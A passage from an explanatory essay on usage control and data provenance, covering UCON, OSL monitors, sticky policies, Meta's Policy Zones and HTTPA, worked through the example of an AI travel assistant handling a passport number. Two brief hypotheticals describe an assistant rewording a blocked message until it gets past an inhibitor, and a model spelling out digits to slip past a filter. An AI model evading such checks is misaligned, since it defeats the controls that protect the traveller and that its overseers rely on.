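before payment: credit(assistant) := credit(assistant) − price(booking)
```

The arrow means that a payment requires enough credit but may also have to meet other conditions, so the rule about asking first can still stop it. The credit starts at 600 euros.

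| Attempted payment | Credit before | Result | Credit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight for 400 euros | 600 | Allowed | 200 |
| Hotel for 400 euros | 200 | Refused | 200 |
| Cheaper hotel for 180 euros | 200 | Allowed | 20 |

A decision point that compared each payment with a fixed limit of 600 would have allowed the first two and spent 800.

The timing of the update matters. If the software deducts 400 euros before paying and the airline then rejects the card, it has to put the money back, or the traveller loses most of the budget to a failed booking. If it deducts only after paying, two payments of 400 euros made at the same time could both pass the test. Park and Sandhu mention locking the attribute during an update as one solution but leave such details to the system's builder. They also assume that attribute values come from a trusted source, but the recorded credit would be wrong if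 a hotel added a tourist tax at the front desk.

The counter is harder to maintain when several machines can spend. In *Decentralized Distributed Data Usage Control*, Kelbert and Pretschner study policies that depend on events in more than one place. They give each machine its own decision point and work out when the machines need to consult one another, because a single central decision point would require sending every event on every machine across the network. In one of their examples, only one person at a time may edit a document, and nobody may edit it after the finance chief has archived it. The machines have to find out whether anyone else is editing until the document is archived, after which each machine can refuse edits without consulting the others.

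If the traveller allowed a sub-agent to pay for the hotel, the sub-agent and the assistant would need to share a counter in the same way. A simpler solution is to give the sub-agent 200 euros and leave the assistant 400. Neither would then have to check with the other before spending, but the sub-agent might turn down a 220-euro hotel that the traveller could afford.

UCON is less useful for the deletion rule. Its obligations must be met before or during a use, and Park and Sandhu's core model excludes obligations that affect only future requests. Treating storage of the number as a use that must stop after 24 hours would not solve this, because revoking the right to store a number does not erase it.

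### Preventing a violation or detecting one

*Distributed Usage Control* (Pretschner, Hilty and Basin, 2006), from a group at ETH Zurich, directly addresses requirements about the future. It describes a data provider that releases data to a data consumer, either of which may be a person's device or a company's system. A consumer can also pass the data on, becoming a provider to the next consumer in a chain. For example, a mobile network receives a phone's location and passes it to a service provider. If the subscriber wants the service provider to delete the location afterwards, the network has to pass on that requirement too. The traveller, the assistant and the airline form a similar chain.

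Pretschner and colleagues use "obligation" for any requirement on the consumer's future behaviour, including prohibitions such as not redistributing data. They sort these requirements by what the provider can do about violations. A mechanism on the consumer's machine can prevent violations of some requirements. For others, the provider can only detect a violation and respond, perhaps with a penalty, a lower trust rating or legal action. They compare this second case to traffic lights, where the police cannot stop drivers from going through a red light but can install cameras and fine those who do. If the provider can neither prevent nor detect a violation, it has to trust the consumer.

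Sometimes the provider can replace a requirement it cannot observe with a weaker one that it can. Pretschner and colleagues give the example of deletion. It is difficult to see whether data is really gone, but a system may be able to show that it ran the delete command. They require that anyone who breaks the weaker rule has also broken the original. A company that deleted the passport number would therefore not be penalized by mistake, but a company that ran the command and kept another copy would escape a penalty.

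### The 24-hour rule as a formula

In *A Policy Language for Distributed Usage Control*, Hilty, Pretschner and colleagues designed the Obligation Specification Language (OSL) to make such rules precise. They based it on interviews with public administrations, health care providers, military organisations and companies. They found that people always set a time limit for an action, even if it was two years, rather than asking for it to be done "eventually".

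OSL divides time into steps and describes a system's behaviour as the sequence of events that occur at each step. With steps of one hour, the traveller's deletion rule looks like this:

```
within(24, Efst((delete, {(object, passport-number)})))
```

"Efst" refers to the start of an event, and "within" means it must occur at least once in the next 24 steps. The rule takes effect when the assistant receives the number and commits to the terms, so the policy's author does not need to know the date in advance, as in ODRL.

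*Monitors for Usage Control*, by Hilty, Pretschner and colleagues, explains how software can check such a formula as events arrive. The monitor treats the rule as fulfilled once no later event could break it, and as violated once no later event could satisfy it. If five hours have passed since the assistant read the number and it hasn't deleted it, the rule is in a middle state, neither fulfilled nor violated. If the assistant deletes the number in the sixth hour, the monitor records the rule as fulfilled and stops checking. If 24 hours pass without a deletion, the monitor records a violation and triggers the penalty. The middle state avoids ODRL's problem with future deletions. A rule never to share the number would stay in that state until someone broke it, so a monitor would have to keep checking for as long as any copy existed.

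Computing power was not the obstacle even in 2007, when their prototype followed 1,000 obligations at once on a laptop-class processor with 1 GB of memory. A new signal arrived every 150 milliseconds on average, and the prototype processed each one in under 100 milliseconds.

The signals are a bigger problem. They have to match what happens on the consumer's machine, and nobody may tamper with the software that sends them or alter or block them on the way. Hilty and colleagues leave open how to guarantee any of this. In the trip task, the signals would come from software that the assistant's vendor runs, so the vendor could keep the number and still report deleting it.

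Even an honest vendor would have to decide what "delete" covers. OSL lets a policy name events but does not define which computer operations those names refer to. The Technical University of Munich's *Overview* of its usage control work points out that a downloaded picture exists as network packets, a browser object, screen pixels and a cached file. The passport number can spread in the same way. If the assistant deletes it from its notes and the monitor counts that as the deletion, the rule is fulfilled while other copies remain. The assistant could also read the number again from the traveller's mail an hour later, which should start a new 24-hour period.

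An alternative to waiting for a violation is to have the consumer's machine carry out the deletion automatically. Pretschner, Hilty and colleagues, in *Mechanisms for Usage Control*, define an "Eraser" that deletes an object a set time after the machine stored it, unless something else has deleted it already. It belongs to one of four classes of mechanism, all of which would have a use in the trip task:

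| Class | What it does | Example from the trip task |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibitor | Blocks an action | Refuses a payment larger than the remaining credit |
| Delayer | Postpones an action | Holds a payment until the traveller has answered |
| Modifier | Changes an action | Removes everything except the dates from a message to the sub-agent |
| Executor | Adds an action | Deletes the passport number after 24 hours |

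According to Pretschner and colleagues, inhibitors and executors could enforce every policy by themselves, and the other two are there for convenience. That convenience would matter a good deal to an AI agent, because if an inhibitor blocked an overlong message to the sub-agent, the assistant might keep rewording it until a version got through.

Other researchers have since designed many more usage control languages. Akaichi (2022), in *Usage Control for Decentralized Systems*, found that most suit one field, such as mobile software or cloud computing. The general-purpose ones had either not been tested on a realistic case or been tested in only one field, so it is uncertain how well any of them would handle a task that mixes mail, payments and identity documents.

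### Policies that travel with the data

A mechanism on the recipient's machine can only apply a policy that has reached it. In *Sticky Policies*, Pearson and Casassa Mont of Hewlett-Packard's research laboratory observe that organisations often look after personal data well internally, but the risk of misuse rises sharply once the data leaves. They argue that contracts need technical support, which a sticky policy partly provides by staying attached to the data as it moves between organisations.

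Kelbert and Pretschner (2013), in *Data Usage Control Enforcement in Distributed Systems*, built a working version for the OpenBSD operating system. In their example, a company's chief executive wants business reports to stay inside the finance department. Software on each computer monitors the basic requests that programs make to the operating system and records which files and programs may contain a protected report. When a program tries to send something over the network, the software pauses the transfer and notifies the receiving computer of the incoming protected data and the policies that apply to it. The data is sent only after the receiving computer installs the policies. If that computer does not respond correctly, the software blocks the transfer.

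Kelbert and Pretschner measured the delay by sending files between two computers ten times for each setting. In the best case the computers exchanged policy information only once per transfer, and in the worst case they did so every time the sending program wrote to the network. These are the average times in seconds for some of the tests:

| File and protocol | No usage control | Best case | Worst case |
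|---|---|---|---|
| 100 KB by FTP | 0.017 | 0.215 | 0.240 |
| 100 KB by HTTP | 0.014 | 0.120 | 0.145 |
| 4 MB by HTTP | 0.365 | 0.560 | 2.153 |
| 128 MB by FTP | 11.5 | 13.1 | 19.0 |
| 128 MB by HTTP | 11.5 | 14.4 | 64.8 |

The worst HTTP result came from a web server that split the largest file into about 33,000 writes, eight times as many as the FTP server. Kelbert and Pretschner expect ordinary use to be close to the best case, because programs seldom read new protected data while they are sending. The test policy always allowed the transfer, so the figures exclude the time needed to evaluate a real policy. For a passport number, a delay of a fifth of a second would hardly matter compared with the time a language model takes to answer.

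A more serious problem for an AI agent is that this kind of tracking is deliberately cautious. The software does not track data inside a program, so it treats anything the program sends as possibly containing any protected data the program has read. Once the assistant had read the passport number, even a message containing only the travel dates would count as a copy of the number, and a rule against sharing it would block the message. The assistant's developer could keep the number in a separate program that fills in the booking form, so that the language model never reads it. This would also avoid most of the copies that the deletion rule would otherwise have to reach.

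A related weakness of sticky policies is that they stay the same when the data changes. Say an accounting program turns the booking into an expense report with the price and dates. If the original policy stays attached, the program has to delete the report after 24 hours, even though the report no longer contains the passport number.

*Perennial Semantic Data Terms of Use for Decentralized Web* (Zhao and Zhao, 2024) addresses this by having software derive a new policy for each output. The data's owner writes a policy for the data, and an app's developer writes one describing what the app takes in, what it produces and for what purpose. A reasoning program checks whether the two are compatible, lists the obligations that apply, and works out the policy for the output. The owner can tie a rule to a particular part of the data. In the paper's example, Alice has a rule against a certain payment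 processor using her payment details, which applies only as long as those details are present. The traveller could tie the deletion rule to the passport number in the same way, and the rule would then not apply to the expense report.

Zhao and Zhao built their language into Solid, a system in which people keep data in personal stores and give apps access to it. Their approach should save people from writing a new policy for every app, but the reasoning program relies on the developer's description. If a developer wrongly declares that the expense report leaves out the passport number, the program will drop the deletion rule even though the report still contains the number.

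### Trusting the recipient's machine

Every mechanism described so far runs at least partly on a machine that belongs to the recipient. Kelbert and Pretschner's prototype is secure only if users cannot alter the hardware or software and have no administrator rights, since an administrator could switch it off. It also monitors only TCP traffic, so a user could send a report out by another network protocol, over Bluetooth or on a USB stick unless the company blocked those routes. An outsider could also write a program that gives the expected responses and then ignores the policies. Certificates would help the company determine whom to hold liable, but would not prevent this.

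Trusted computing is the usual answer to fake or altered software. A security chip in the recipient's machine records a fingerprint of each important program as it starts and signs the record with a key that the machine's owner cannot extract. The sender compares the fingerprints with those of software it trusts, and withholds the data if they differ. This is called remote attestation. *A Trustworthy Usage Control Enforcement Framework* (Neisse, Pretschner and Di Giacomo, 2013) describes a system that uses trusted computing and enforces policies both in an operating system and in the software that passes messages between a company's applications.

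Attestation can show that the expected software is running, but not that the software is free of faults or recognises every copy of a passport number. The sender also needs an up-to-date list of acceptable software versions. A traveller could not maintain one for every airline, so an outside body would have to.

Attestation also cannot control what people do with information they have seen. Pretschner and colleagues concede in *Mechanisms for Usage Control* that somebody can always photograph the screen. Similarly, a language model that has read the passport number could write the digits as words in a search query, and a filter looking for the original number would miss them. Enforcement is therefore much easier before the model sees the number than after.

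Pretschner and colleagues wrote in 2006 that they saw no fundamental difference between usage control for privacy and for intellectual property, though they admitted that this needed more support. The technology may well be the same, but the bargaining positions differ. Park and Sandhu note that in DRM the company controls what a customer does with its product, whereas in privacy the customer wants to control the company. A film studio can refuse to release films to players that lack its protection software, but a traveller who refuses to deal with airlines that lack usage control will probably be unable to fly.

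The Zurich group expected the first real uses to be inside mobile networks, banks, supermarket chains, military organisations and government departments. These organisations have more control over their computers, and violations there are more likely to be accidental. Kelbert and Pretschner also expected usage control to become a reality in closed or nearly closed environments, but were unsure about open ones.

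### What data space connectors block

European data spaces are between the two, because the participants are separate companies that have all agreed to common rules and software. Each company runs a connector, a program that negotiates terms with other companies' connectors and manages data transfers. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) examines the connector from Eclipse Dataspace Components (EDC), the reference software for Catena-X (the car industry's data space) and a growing number of other data spaces.

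One part of the connector negotiates an agreement and evaluates its ODRL policy at a decision point. Another part transfers the data, but only to a recipient with a valid token. Lee and Lee found that the provider's connector always builds the agreement from its stored policy, never from the text the other side sends, so a company cannot loosen the terms by sending back an edited copy.

Suppose an airline shares passenger records with a hotel chain through such a connector. The airline could write all the terms below into the agreement, but the connector would enforce only some of them.

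| Term or event | What the EDC connector does |
|---|---|
| The policy does not allow the hotel chain's request | Refuses the transfer |
| The hotel chain presents an invalid token | Refuses the transfer |
| The policy stops allowing a transfer that is under way | Can end the transfer |
| Remove passengers' names before release | Nothing; it sends the records as they are |
| Delete the records after 30 days | Nothing |
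| Keep a record of how the data was used | Nothing |

The first three are access control, plus an ongoing check like those in UCON. The other three are duties, and ODRL's specification assigns no component to carry them out. A company can add its own software for this, and Lee and Lee, who work for a South Korean trade network, propose one such component. They acknowledge that other systems descended from the International Data Spaces project enforce duties in production. So the gap is partly a design choice in the most common connector, although no component on the airline's side could make the hotel chain delete its copy.

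The International Data Spaces Association distinguishes intercepting a use of data before it happens from logging it for later review, which it calls "detective enforcement". Logging is less demanding because it does not have to stop anything, but the hotel chain still has to supply the log of what it does with the records.

Companies put up with this because they know whom they are dealing with. Lee and Lee explain that participants honour their duties because each is an organisation that has signed a contract, and the other side can sue it. The arrangement weakens when the program handling the data is an AI agent several delegations removed from the company that signed.

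The traveller is in a weaker position than either company. The airline can negotiate a 30-day limit with the hotel chain and sue if the chain violates it, while the traveller has signed neither that agreement nor the data space's rules. A 24-hour limit on the passport number would bind the hotel chain only if the airline chose to include it in the agreement, and the traveller would have no connector, log or contract through which to find out what happened to the number.

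## Checking purpose limits inside one company

Usage control is hard to enforce once data reaches a machine that somebody else owns. Microsoft and Meta avoided this problem by applying purpose rules only to their own systems, where they could see the code, the data and the jobs that used it. Microsoft's tools, which it ran on the data behind its Bing search engine, check records of what programs have done for violations. Meta's Policy Zones can also stop a program before it breaks a rule.

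### Legalease and the people who write the rules

Bing's programmers used to learn what its privacy policy required through a series of meetings. Lawyers wrote the policy, staff called privacy champions worked out what it meant for each product, developers changed the code, and auditors later asked whether the change was still in place. Sen, Guha and colleagues, in *Bootstrapping Privacy Compliance in Big Data Systems* (2014), report that a single step could take weeks. They designed a language, Legalease, in which lawyers and champions could write rules that software could check.

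A Legalease policy consists of nested "allow" and "deny" clauses, each an exception to the one around it. A travel company that used passport numbers only for bookings, and kept them away from interns, could write:

```
DENY DataType PassportNumber
EXCEPT
  ALLOW UseForPurpose Booking
  EXCEPT
    DENY AccessByRole Intern
```

The innermost clause that applies decides the case. A booking program run by the ticketing team may use the number, but the same program run by an intern may not, and neither may a marketing program. Adding an exception changes only the clause that contains it. Sen and colleagues also prove that a policy either allows or denies each case, never both, so Legalease avoids ODRL's uncertainty about actions that no rule mentions.

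Rules can refer to the type of data, the purpose, where the data is stored and the role of the person using it. Labels can also record what has happened to the data. Sen and colleagues give the example of an invented promise not to use full IP addresses, which can reveal a person's rough location, for advertising. In Legalease, a champion could deny that use except for addresses with the last part removed.

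To test the language, Sen and colleagues asked 12 Microsoft employees, mostly privacy champions with little programming experience, to translate nine clauses of Bing's published policy into it. They spent an average of 2.4 minutes on a one-page introduction and 14.3 minutes on the clauses, and scored 4.65 out of 5 for correctness. This is encouraging for such a short lesson, but the researchers gave them the list of terms to choose from, and someone still had to decide beforehand what counted as advertising.

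### How Grok labelled Bing's data

W3C had complained that EPAL did not define which data belonged to which category. Bing had the same problem with 32 million files and about 77,000 data-processing jobs a day. Microsoft addressed it with Grok, which maps how data moves between files, programs and people. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Bing was already using Grok the year before Legalease, but writing policies for it was cumbersome.

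Grok takes its labels from several kinds of evidence and gives each label a confidence level:

| Evidence | What it indicates | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of jobs, files and users | Where data is stored and who uses it | High |
| The team that ran a job | The purpose of the job | Low |
| Names of columns and variables | The type of data | Low |
| A developer's confirmation | The type of data | High |

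After the team had gone through about 150,000 column names, one person spent a week writing the patterns for them. A column with "email" in its name probably holds email addresses, but "emailResponseRate" holds a number, so the patterns needed about 2,500 exceptions.

Grok then copies each label to any column that a program derives from the labelled one. This works well because Bing's programmers wrote their jobs in Scope, which is similar to the database query language SQL, and the code shows which input columns affect each output column. Grok can therefore follow one column through a job without labelling all the others, whereas Kelbert and Pretschner's software had to assume that a program's output might contain anything the program had read.

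Asking developers to confirm labels is slow, so the team started with the code that affected the largest unconfirmed parts of the map. Twelve developer teams checked an average of 18 items each. Copying their answers along the data flows gave 60 percent of the map high-confidence labels. The checker ranks possible violations by the confidence of the labels involved, so auditors can begin with the most likely ones.

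A team of five set up the system. It took 20 minutes a day to update the map and another 10 to check four weeks of data use against Bing's policy. Microsoft could therefore check whether its past data use would have complied with a proposed promise before publishing it. Anupam Datta, one of Sen's co-authors, told Carnegie Mellon that companies sometimes hesitate to strengthen their policies because they are unsure they can comply.

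Sen and colleagues could not tell how many violations Grok missed, because they had no complete set of correct labels. They also acknowledge that Grok offers only weak protection against developers who deliberately mislabel data. The purpose labels are especially uncertain. Grok labels a job as abuse detection if the abuse-detection team runs it, which is better evidence than a purpose declared in the program itself. But this method would miss a team member who used the same access to answer a marketing question.

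Deletion was also hard to check, because Bing's developers had three ways to arrange it and Grok could detect only one. Grok therefore calculated when each piece of data was due for deletion and flagged any use in the two weeks before that date, so that auditors could ask the team about its deletion plans. A two-week warning is sensible for data with an 18-month limit, but not for the traveller's passport number, which must be deleted within 24 hours.

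### How Meta's Policy Zones block a flow

According to the FTC's *Order to Show Cause*, a 2012 order barred Meta, then called Facebook, from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required a privacy programme with independent assessments. A 2020 order expanded that programme. In 2021, Facebook engineers wrote in an internal report that the company often did not know where personal data was or how it was using it, according to Engadget's *Leaked document indicates Facebook has little insight*. A spokesperson denied that the report showed the company could not comply with privacy laws, according to IAPP's *Leaked document suggests difficulty of controlling collected user data*.

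Meta (2024) explains that it had relied on checks inside individual programs and access lists for individual datasets. Engineers had to keep data for different purposes apart and audit the checks whenever the code changed. With Policy Zones, they attach a label to the data, and anything derived from it must be at least as restricted as the original. Meta (2025) describes how this works for records about messages, such as delivery times:

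1. The program that collects the records labels them MESSAGING_DATA.
2. An engineer writes an SQL query that counts each person's messages per day and saves the counts in a new table.
3. A parser works out which tables the query reads and writes.
4. A decision point checks that the purpose is allowed and that the new table has the same label.
5. If so, the decision point issues a signed token, which the data warehouse checks before it releases the records.

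If the new table lacks the label, the engineer can add it, drop the query, or ask to have the flow reclassified so that the output no longer needs the restriction. When Meta introduces a rule, it can first run the system in logging mode, which records violations without blocking them. After engineers fix the existing flows, Meta turns on enforcement.

The same checks apply to AI model training. An engineer building a spam filter declares the type of model, and the system checks whether that type may use messaging data. A training job that uses data from Meta's AI glasses starts only if all its datasets are permitted for that purpose, according to Meta's *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025). Policy Zones checks tens of millions of data flows a day across the warehouse.

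Labels that follow data can spread too far, a problem engineers call label creep. If a query reads a messaging table but saves nothing sensitive from it, the result still gets the label. Reclassifying the result solves this, but people could also use reclassification to get around the rules. Meta therefore requires separate safeguards, such as expert review or a mathematical technique that hides individuals' data.

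Meta began with a much more expressive policy language that could capture most of these exceptions. Engineers found it very hard to understand why the system had blocked them, so Meta replaced the language with plain labels and handled the subtler cases through reclassification. EPAL and ODRL moved towards more detailed rules instead. Meta's experience suggests that people who have to fix a blocked program need a rule they can understand quickly, even if some cases then need human review.

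### Letting a language model choose the labels

Meta now also uses language models to classify its data. Meta's *Privacy-Aware Infrastructure in the AI-Native Era* (2026) gives the example of a field called "age", which might mean a person's age or the time left before a temporary file expires. A wrong label can block harmless work or leave personal data unprotected. Better instructions did not reliably fix the mistake, which stopped once the model's input included the code that defined the field and information about where its data came from.

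Fixed rules settle about 85 percent of cases in a few milliseconds. A language model handles the other 15 percent, which takes seconds and about 400 times as much computing power. When the model repeatedly labels a kind of data correctly, engineers can turn the pattern into a new fixed rule, but a person must approve any rule that could change how Meta protects sensitive data.

Meta sends a label to a human reviewer if the model's confidence is low, if three separate checks by another model give different results, or if the label involves rare sensitive data, where a miss would be harmful. Overall accuracy would hide such misses. One of Meta's classifiers labeled almost everything non-sensitive and still had high accuracy, because little of the data was sensitive. Meta does not report how often the current system mislabels data.

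### What the work cost

Connecting Policy Zones to Meta's many systems took years. Meta reports that implementing and auditing a complex requirement may take hundreds or thousands of engineers. At first, the checks also used too much computing power for Meta's busiest systems, until engineers made them ten times more efficient. Better tools later reduced the manual work, but some programs in languages other than SQL remained hard to track, so Meta kept their data separate, as it had before.

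The labelling also drew on an existing inventory of millions of datasets and other data assets, which Meta (2025) says it had catalogued over ten years. Meta (2025) also says its wider privacy work involves more than 100,000 compliance tasks a year, many of them for product teams. Meta's *Privacy Progress Update* says the company has spent more than $8 billion on the whole privacy programme since 2019 and has over 3,000 people working mainly on privacy. These totals cover far more than Policy Zones.

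Bing's system took much less work, but it did less. It checked one data platform, whose jobs were already written in a restricted language, and left auditors to deal with violations. Meta's system also had to cover web servers and AI training, and to block violations without breaking the company's products.

### Why these systems got further than P3P

Both companies got their rules working on live systems, though neither has shown how much misuse this prevented. Their biggest advantage over P3P was probably that each company owned its own policy, code and data. A webmaster could publish a false P3P policy without changing what the website did. At Meta, a missing label can stop an engineer's job from running, so somebody has to deal with it.

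When a purpose check blocks an engineer's program, the engineer may be tempted to attach whatever label will pass, just as webmasters pasted in whatever privacy policy Internet Explorer would accept. Meta can do more about this because it controls who may create, attach or remove a label, can see what the program does with the data, and counts privacy work in performance reviews. Microsoft had no such power over the websites that sent false policies to its browser.

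Legal pressure explains Meta's spending on privacy better than it explains the technology. Sen and colleagues mention only the FTC's general power to penalise companies that break their own privacy policies, which should have applied to P3P too. But Meta also faced a specific 20-year order and an outside assessor. Its privacy chief, Michel Protti, says the company decided to invest far more in privacy in the summer of 2019, when it settled with the FTC.

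That assessor is also the closest thing to an independent check. Protti (2021) explains in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* that the assessor's reports go to the FTC, the Justice Department and a committee of Meta's board. In May 2023, the FTC said the assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme, which posed substantial risks to the public. Meta (2024) replied that it had addressed all the assessor's 2021 findings, but much of the public version is blacked out.

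These findings concern the whole programme, so they do not show whether Policy Zones works. Outsiders cannot test it as they test GPC, because the flows it controls are inside Meta. Users have to trust the company about the labels, the reclassifications and the list of allowed purposes. They also have no part in writing the rules. A company could use the same technology to enforce a policy that allowed it to do almost anything.

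### When an agent sends data to another company

The company that runs the traveller's assistant could use similar labels on its own machines. It could label the passport number when the assistant first reads it, copy the label to notes and memory, and check every outgoing tool call. *Data Flow Control* (2026) proposes rules of this kind for AI agents that query a database. One example rule removes any result that draws on the receipts of only one person.

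Purpose limits are easy to check for database queries, because the software can trace each result to its sources. It cannot do this for a sentence that a language model writes after reading a mailbox, so even the travel dates would inherit the mailbox's restrictions. A person or program would have to reclassify the dates during the task, without the expert review that Meta can arrange in advance.

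Purpose is also harder to determine. Grok could infer a job's purpose from the team that ran it, but the same assistant may book a flight in the morning and fill in a marketing survey in the afternoon. The purpose would have to come from the traveller's request, and the software outside the model would have to track which tool calls belonged to that request.

Once the passport number reaches the airline, the assistant's company no longer controls the code that handles it or sees what happens to it. Waye (2025) acknowledges in *Policy Zones* that keeping labels consistent across systems is difficult even inside Meta. Meta can order its own teams to use the same labels, but the airline has no reason to adopt the assistant's labels unless a law or contract requires it. It could run its own version of Policy Zones, but that would enforce the airline's rules, which may allow it to keep passport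 numbers for years.

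## Provenance records and checking after the fact

Even if nobody can prevent misuse of the traveller's passport number on the airline's machines, a good record of where the number went could let someone discover the misuse later and act on it. Computer scientists call such a record provenance. It covers where data came from, what people or programs did to it, and who was responsible.

### The trip task as a PROV record

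W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines PROV, the web's standard model for provenance, starting from three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as an email or a passport number. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or generates entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, so in PROV's sense the traveller and the airline are agents as well as the assistant. The relations between these types have past-tense names because PROV describes what has happened, whereas ODRL describes what may or must happen.

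Suppose the assistant has a sub-agent check the travel dates for announced strikes, and then books a flight. In PROV's notation, the main part of the record could look like this:

```
activity(ex:check-strikes, 2027-03-01T08:50:00, 2027-03-01T08:52:00)
used(ex:check-strikes, ex:travel-dates, 2027-03-01T08:50:00)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:strike-report, ex:check-strikes, -)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:check-strikes, ex:sub-agent, -)
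actedOnBehalfOf(ex:sub-agent, ex:assistant, ex:check-strikes)

activity(ex:book-flight, 2027-03-01T09:00:00, 2027-03-01T09:04:00,
  [ex:purpose="booking"])
used(ex:book-flight, ex:passport-number, 2027-03-01T09:00:00)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:flight-request, ex:book-flight, -)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:flight-request, ex:passport-number)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:book-flight, ex:assistant, -)
actedOnBehalfOf(ex:assistant, ex:traveller, ex:book-flight)
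```

The sub-agent acted for the assistant, which acted for the traveller. Under PROV's definition of delegation, whoever hands over a task keeps some responsibility for the outcome. PROV has no term for purpose, but people can add their own attributes, such as "ex:purpose" in this example.

The traveller can now ask whether anyone used the passport number for anything but the booking. Software follows the derivation links from the number to everything made from it, then lists every activity that used the number or any of those things. In this record it finds only the flight booking. If the assistant had tried a second airline, a second activity would appear, so the traveller would at least know that two companies had the number.

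That answer is only as reliable as the log. To rule out another use, the log must record every time the assistant read the number, including from the original email, and every place it wrote the number, such as its notes, its memory and each tool call. It must also record failed attempts, the deletion, and the traveller's request that each tool call served. A component outside the model should write the entries, since a model could leave something out. PROV provides the vocabulary for these records but does not require anyone to keep them.

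### Letting data flow and punishing misuse

In *Information Accountability* (2008), Weitzner, Abelson, Berners-Lee and colleagues argued that society should rely much more on checks after the fact. They thought privacy law and technology had focused too much on keeping information from getting out, which fails when anyone can copy data and software can infer private facts from public ones. They believed even a fully working P3P would have been inadequate, because it would have asked people to make an overwhelming number of choices about future uses they could not predict.

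Weitzner and colleagues' main example is Alice, whose small child has a severe chronic illness. She buys books about it, searches the web and joins support groups. Later she applies for a job and is turned down, and she suspects that a background check marked her as likely to have high family health costs. Weitzner and colleagues argue that the employer's decision caused the harm, whereas a conventional privacy analysis would focus on whether the bookshop or the search engine should have released her data. Alice might be happy for other parents to know about her interest in the illness.

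They took the US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 as their model. It lets credit bureaus collect a great deal of data but restricts how others use the resulting reports, allowing credit and employment decisions but not marketing. People can see their own data and demand corrections. A lender or employer that rejects someone must identify the specific data behind the decision, and violations carry heavy penalties.

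Much of the Act's protection depends on this last duty, because it is how people learn that somebody used their data against them. Alice only suspects this, and the log that could confirm it belongs to the employer, who has good reason not to show it to her. The Act also covers a small number of large, easily identified bureaus, whereas the traveller's data may pass through companies the traveller has never heard of.

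Weitzner and colleagues wanted three technical components: logs at every point where someone uses data, shared vocabularies for writing the rules, and software that reasons over both. Given a log entry, the data's provenance and the relevant rules, the software would determine whether the use was allowed and explain why. In a scenario from MIT CSAIL, where some of the group worked, US health officials investigate a case of drug-resistant tuberculosis while the patient is in a coma. Because they cannot ask the patient for consent, a later check of how they used the records is especially valuable.

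The argument also depends on deterrence, the idea that people are more likely to follow rules if they believe someone will notice a violation. A project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, lists this as a hypothesis still to test.

### HTTPA, a web protocol that keeps an audit trail

The most complete system built on these ideas is HTTPA, or HTTP with Accountability, an extension of the protocol that browsers use to fetch pages. Seneviratne (2014), in *Accountable Systems*, a doctoral thesis that Berners-Lee co-supervised, describes what happens when, for example, a specialist requests a patient's record from a hospital:

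1. The specialist's software asks for the record and proves who is asking.
2. The hospital's server sends the restrictions on the record, such as "treatment only".
3. The specialist's software replies that the specialist accepts them.
4. The server checks that the reply matches the restrictions, sends the record, and logs the transfer in PROV terms.

The log entry contains a pointer to the medical record, not the record itself. A network of servers stores copies of each entry, so if one server altered its copy, that copy would no longer match the others. If the specialist adds notes, compliant software marks the new record as derived from the old one and gives it the same restrictions, according to MIT News' *Who's using your data?*. The patient can press an "Audit" button to see who used the data, when, and for what stated purpose.

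HTTPA does not block misuse after the transfer, but its restrictions can be fairly detailed. Seneviratne's vocabulary includes purposes, limits on the number of copies, and deadlines such as deletion after 30 days, so it could express most of the traveller's rules about the passport number.

Seneviratne ran the log network on 100 servers for 24 hours, with one read and one write every second. Only 78 servers were still running at the end, but response times had not changed noticeably. This was a light load for a system meant to cover the web, and Seneviratne had not yet tested it on very large logs.

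Two studies tested how people would use the system. In the first, 25 people created health profiles, marked some entries as sensitive and looked through a log of simulated events, including one in which a pharmacist passed the patient's medication data to a marketing firm. Eighteen agreed that the events the software flagged were privacy violations, and 21 liked being able to see who had used their data. When Seneviratne asked them to imagine being health workers under the same scrutiny, 16 said they would use the system, and the rest said they would use it only if the law required it.

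The study shows that people can recognise a misuse when it is in the log. But Seneviratne had put the misuse there, and a real pharmacist selling data would have had good reason to keep it out. Each entry also gave whatever purpose the person using the record had declared, so an employee snooping on a celebrity could have entered "treatment".

In the second study, 105 people added captions to other people's photos, first with ordinary tools and then with a browser add-on that displayed each photo's licence and logged what they did. With the add-on, more people checked the licence and fewer altered or shared the photo. This was an improvement, because most of the licences prohibited alterations. But the add-on both displayed the licence and logged people's actions, so the result cannot show that fear of detection changed anyone's behaviour. The comparison is also weakened because everyone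 used the add-on second and the first-round figures were self-reported.

Seneviratne expected hospitals to be among the first to adopt HTTPA but admitted that they had no clear reason to. Hospitals would do the work and might face lawsuits over breaches that had previously gone unnoticed, while patients would get the benefit. P3P had the same problem. The audit button was a version of Berners-Lee's older idea for an "Oh yeah?" button that would explain why a user should trust a web page. No popular browser ever included one, according to *Trust, Accountability, and Autonomy in Knowledge Graph-based AI for Self-determination* (Ibáñez, Kirrane and colleagues, 2023), which Seneviratne co-wrote.

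### Gaps, false entries and sensitive logs

HTTPA is voluntary, and its log stops when someone switches to other software. Seneviratne describes an advertising employee who downloads a photo through HTTPA, agrees not to use it commercially, and then edits and uploads it with an ordinary program. The log records the download and the promise but not the advertisement. Likewise, a log of the trip could show that the airline received the passport number but not what the airline did with it.

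A harder problem is that the party under suspicion usually writes the log. Signed audit trails and copies stored on many servers reveal later changes, but not entries that were false or missing from the start. Comparing two parties' logs would catch some omissions. If the assistant's log shows that it sent the number to an airline and the airline's log shows no delivery, one of them is wrong. This works only for transfers, because there is no second log when the airline's marketing department looks up a number the airline already holds. Meta could check such internal uses with Policy Zones because it ran the machines where they took place.

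Logs can also be sensitive. Seneviratne points out that an entry for a visit to an oncologist suggests cancer even without the medical record. The hospital system therefore encrypted its entries, but the photo system did not. The design had no complete defence against an administrator reading the raw log on a server's disk. In the trip task, a log that contained the passport number would break the 24-hour rule. Logging a pointer to the number instead avoids that, but the log would still reveal where the traveller went, when, and with which companies. The log would also have to be kept longer than the number, since nobody could otherwise check that the assistant had deleted the number on time.

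### Harm that an audit cannot undo

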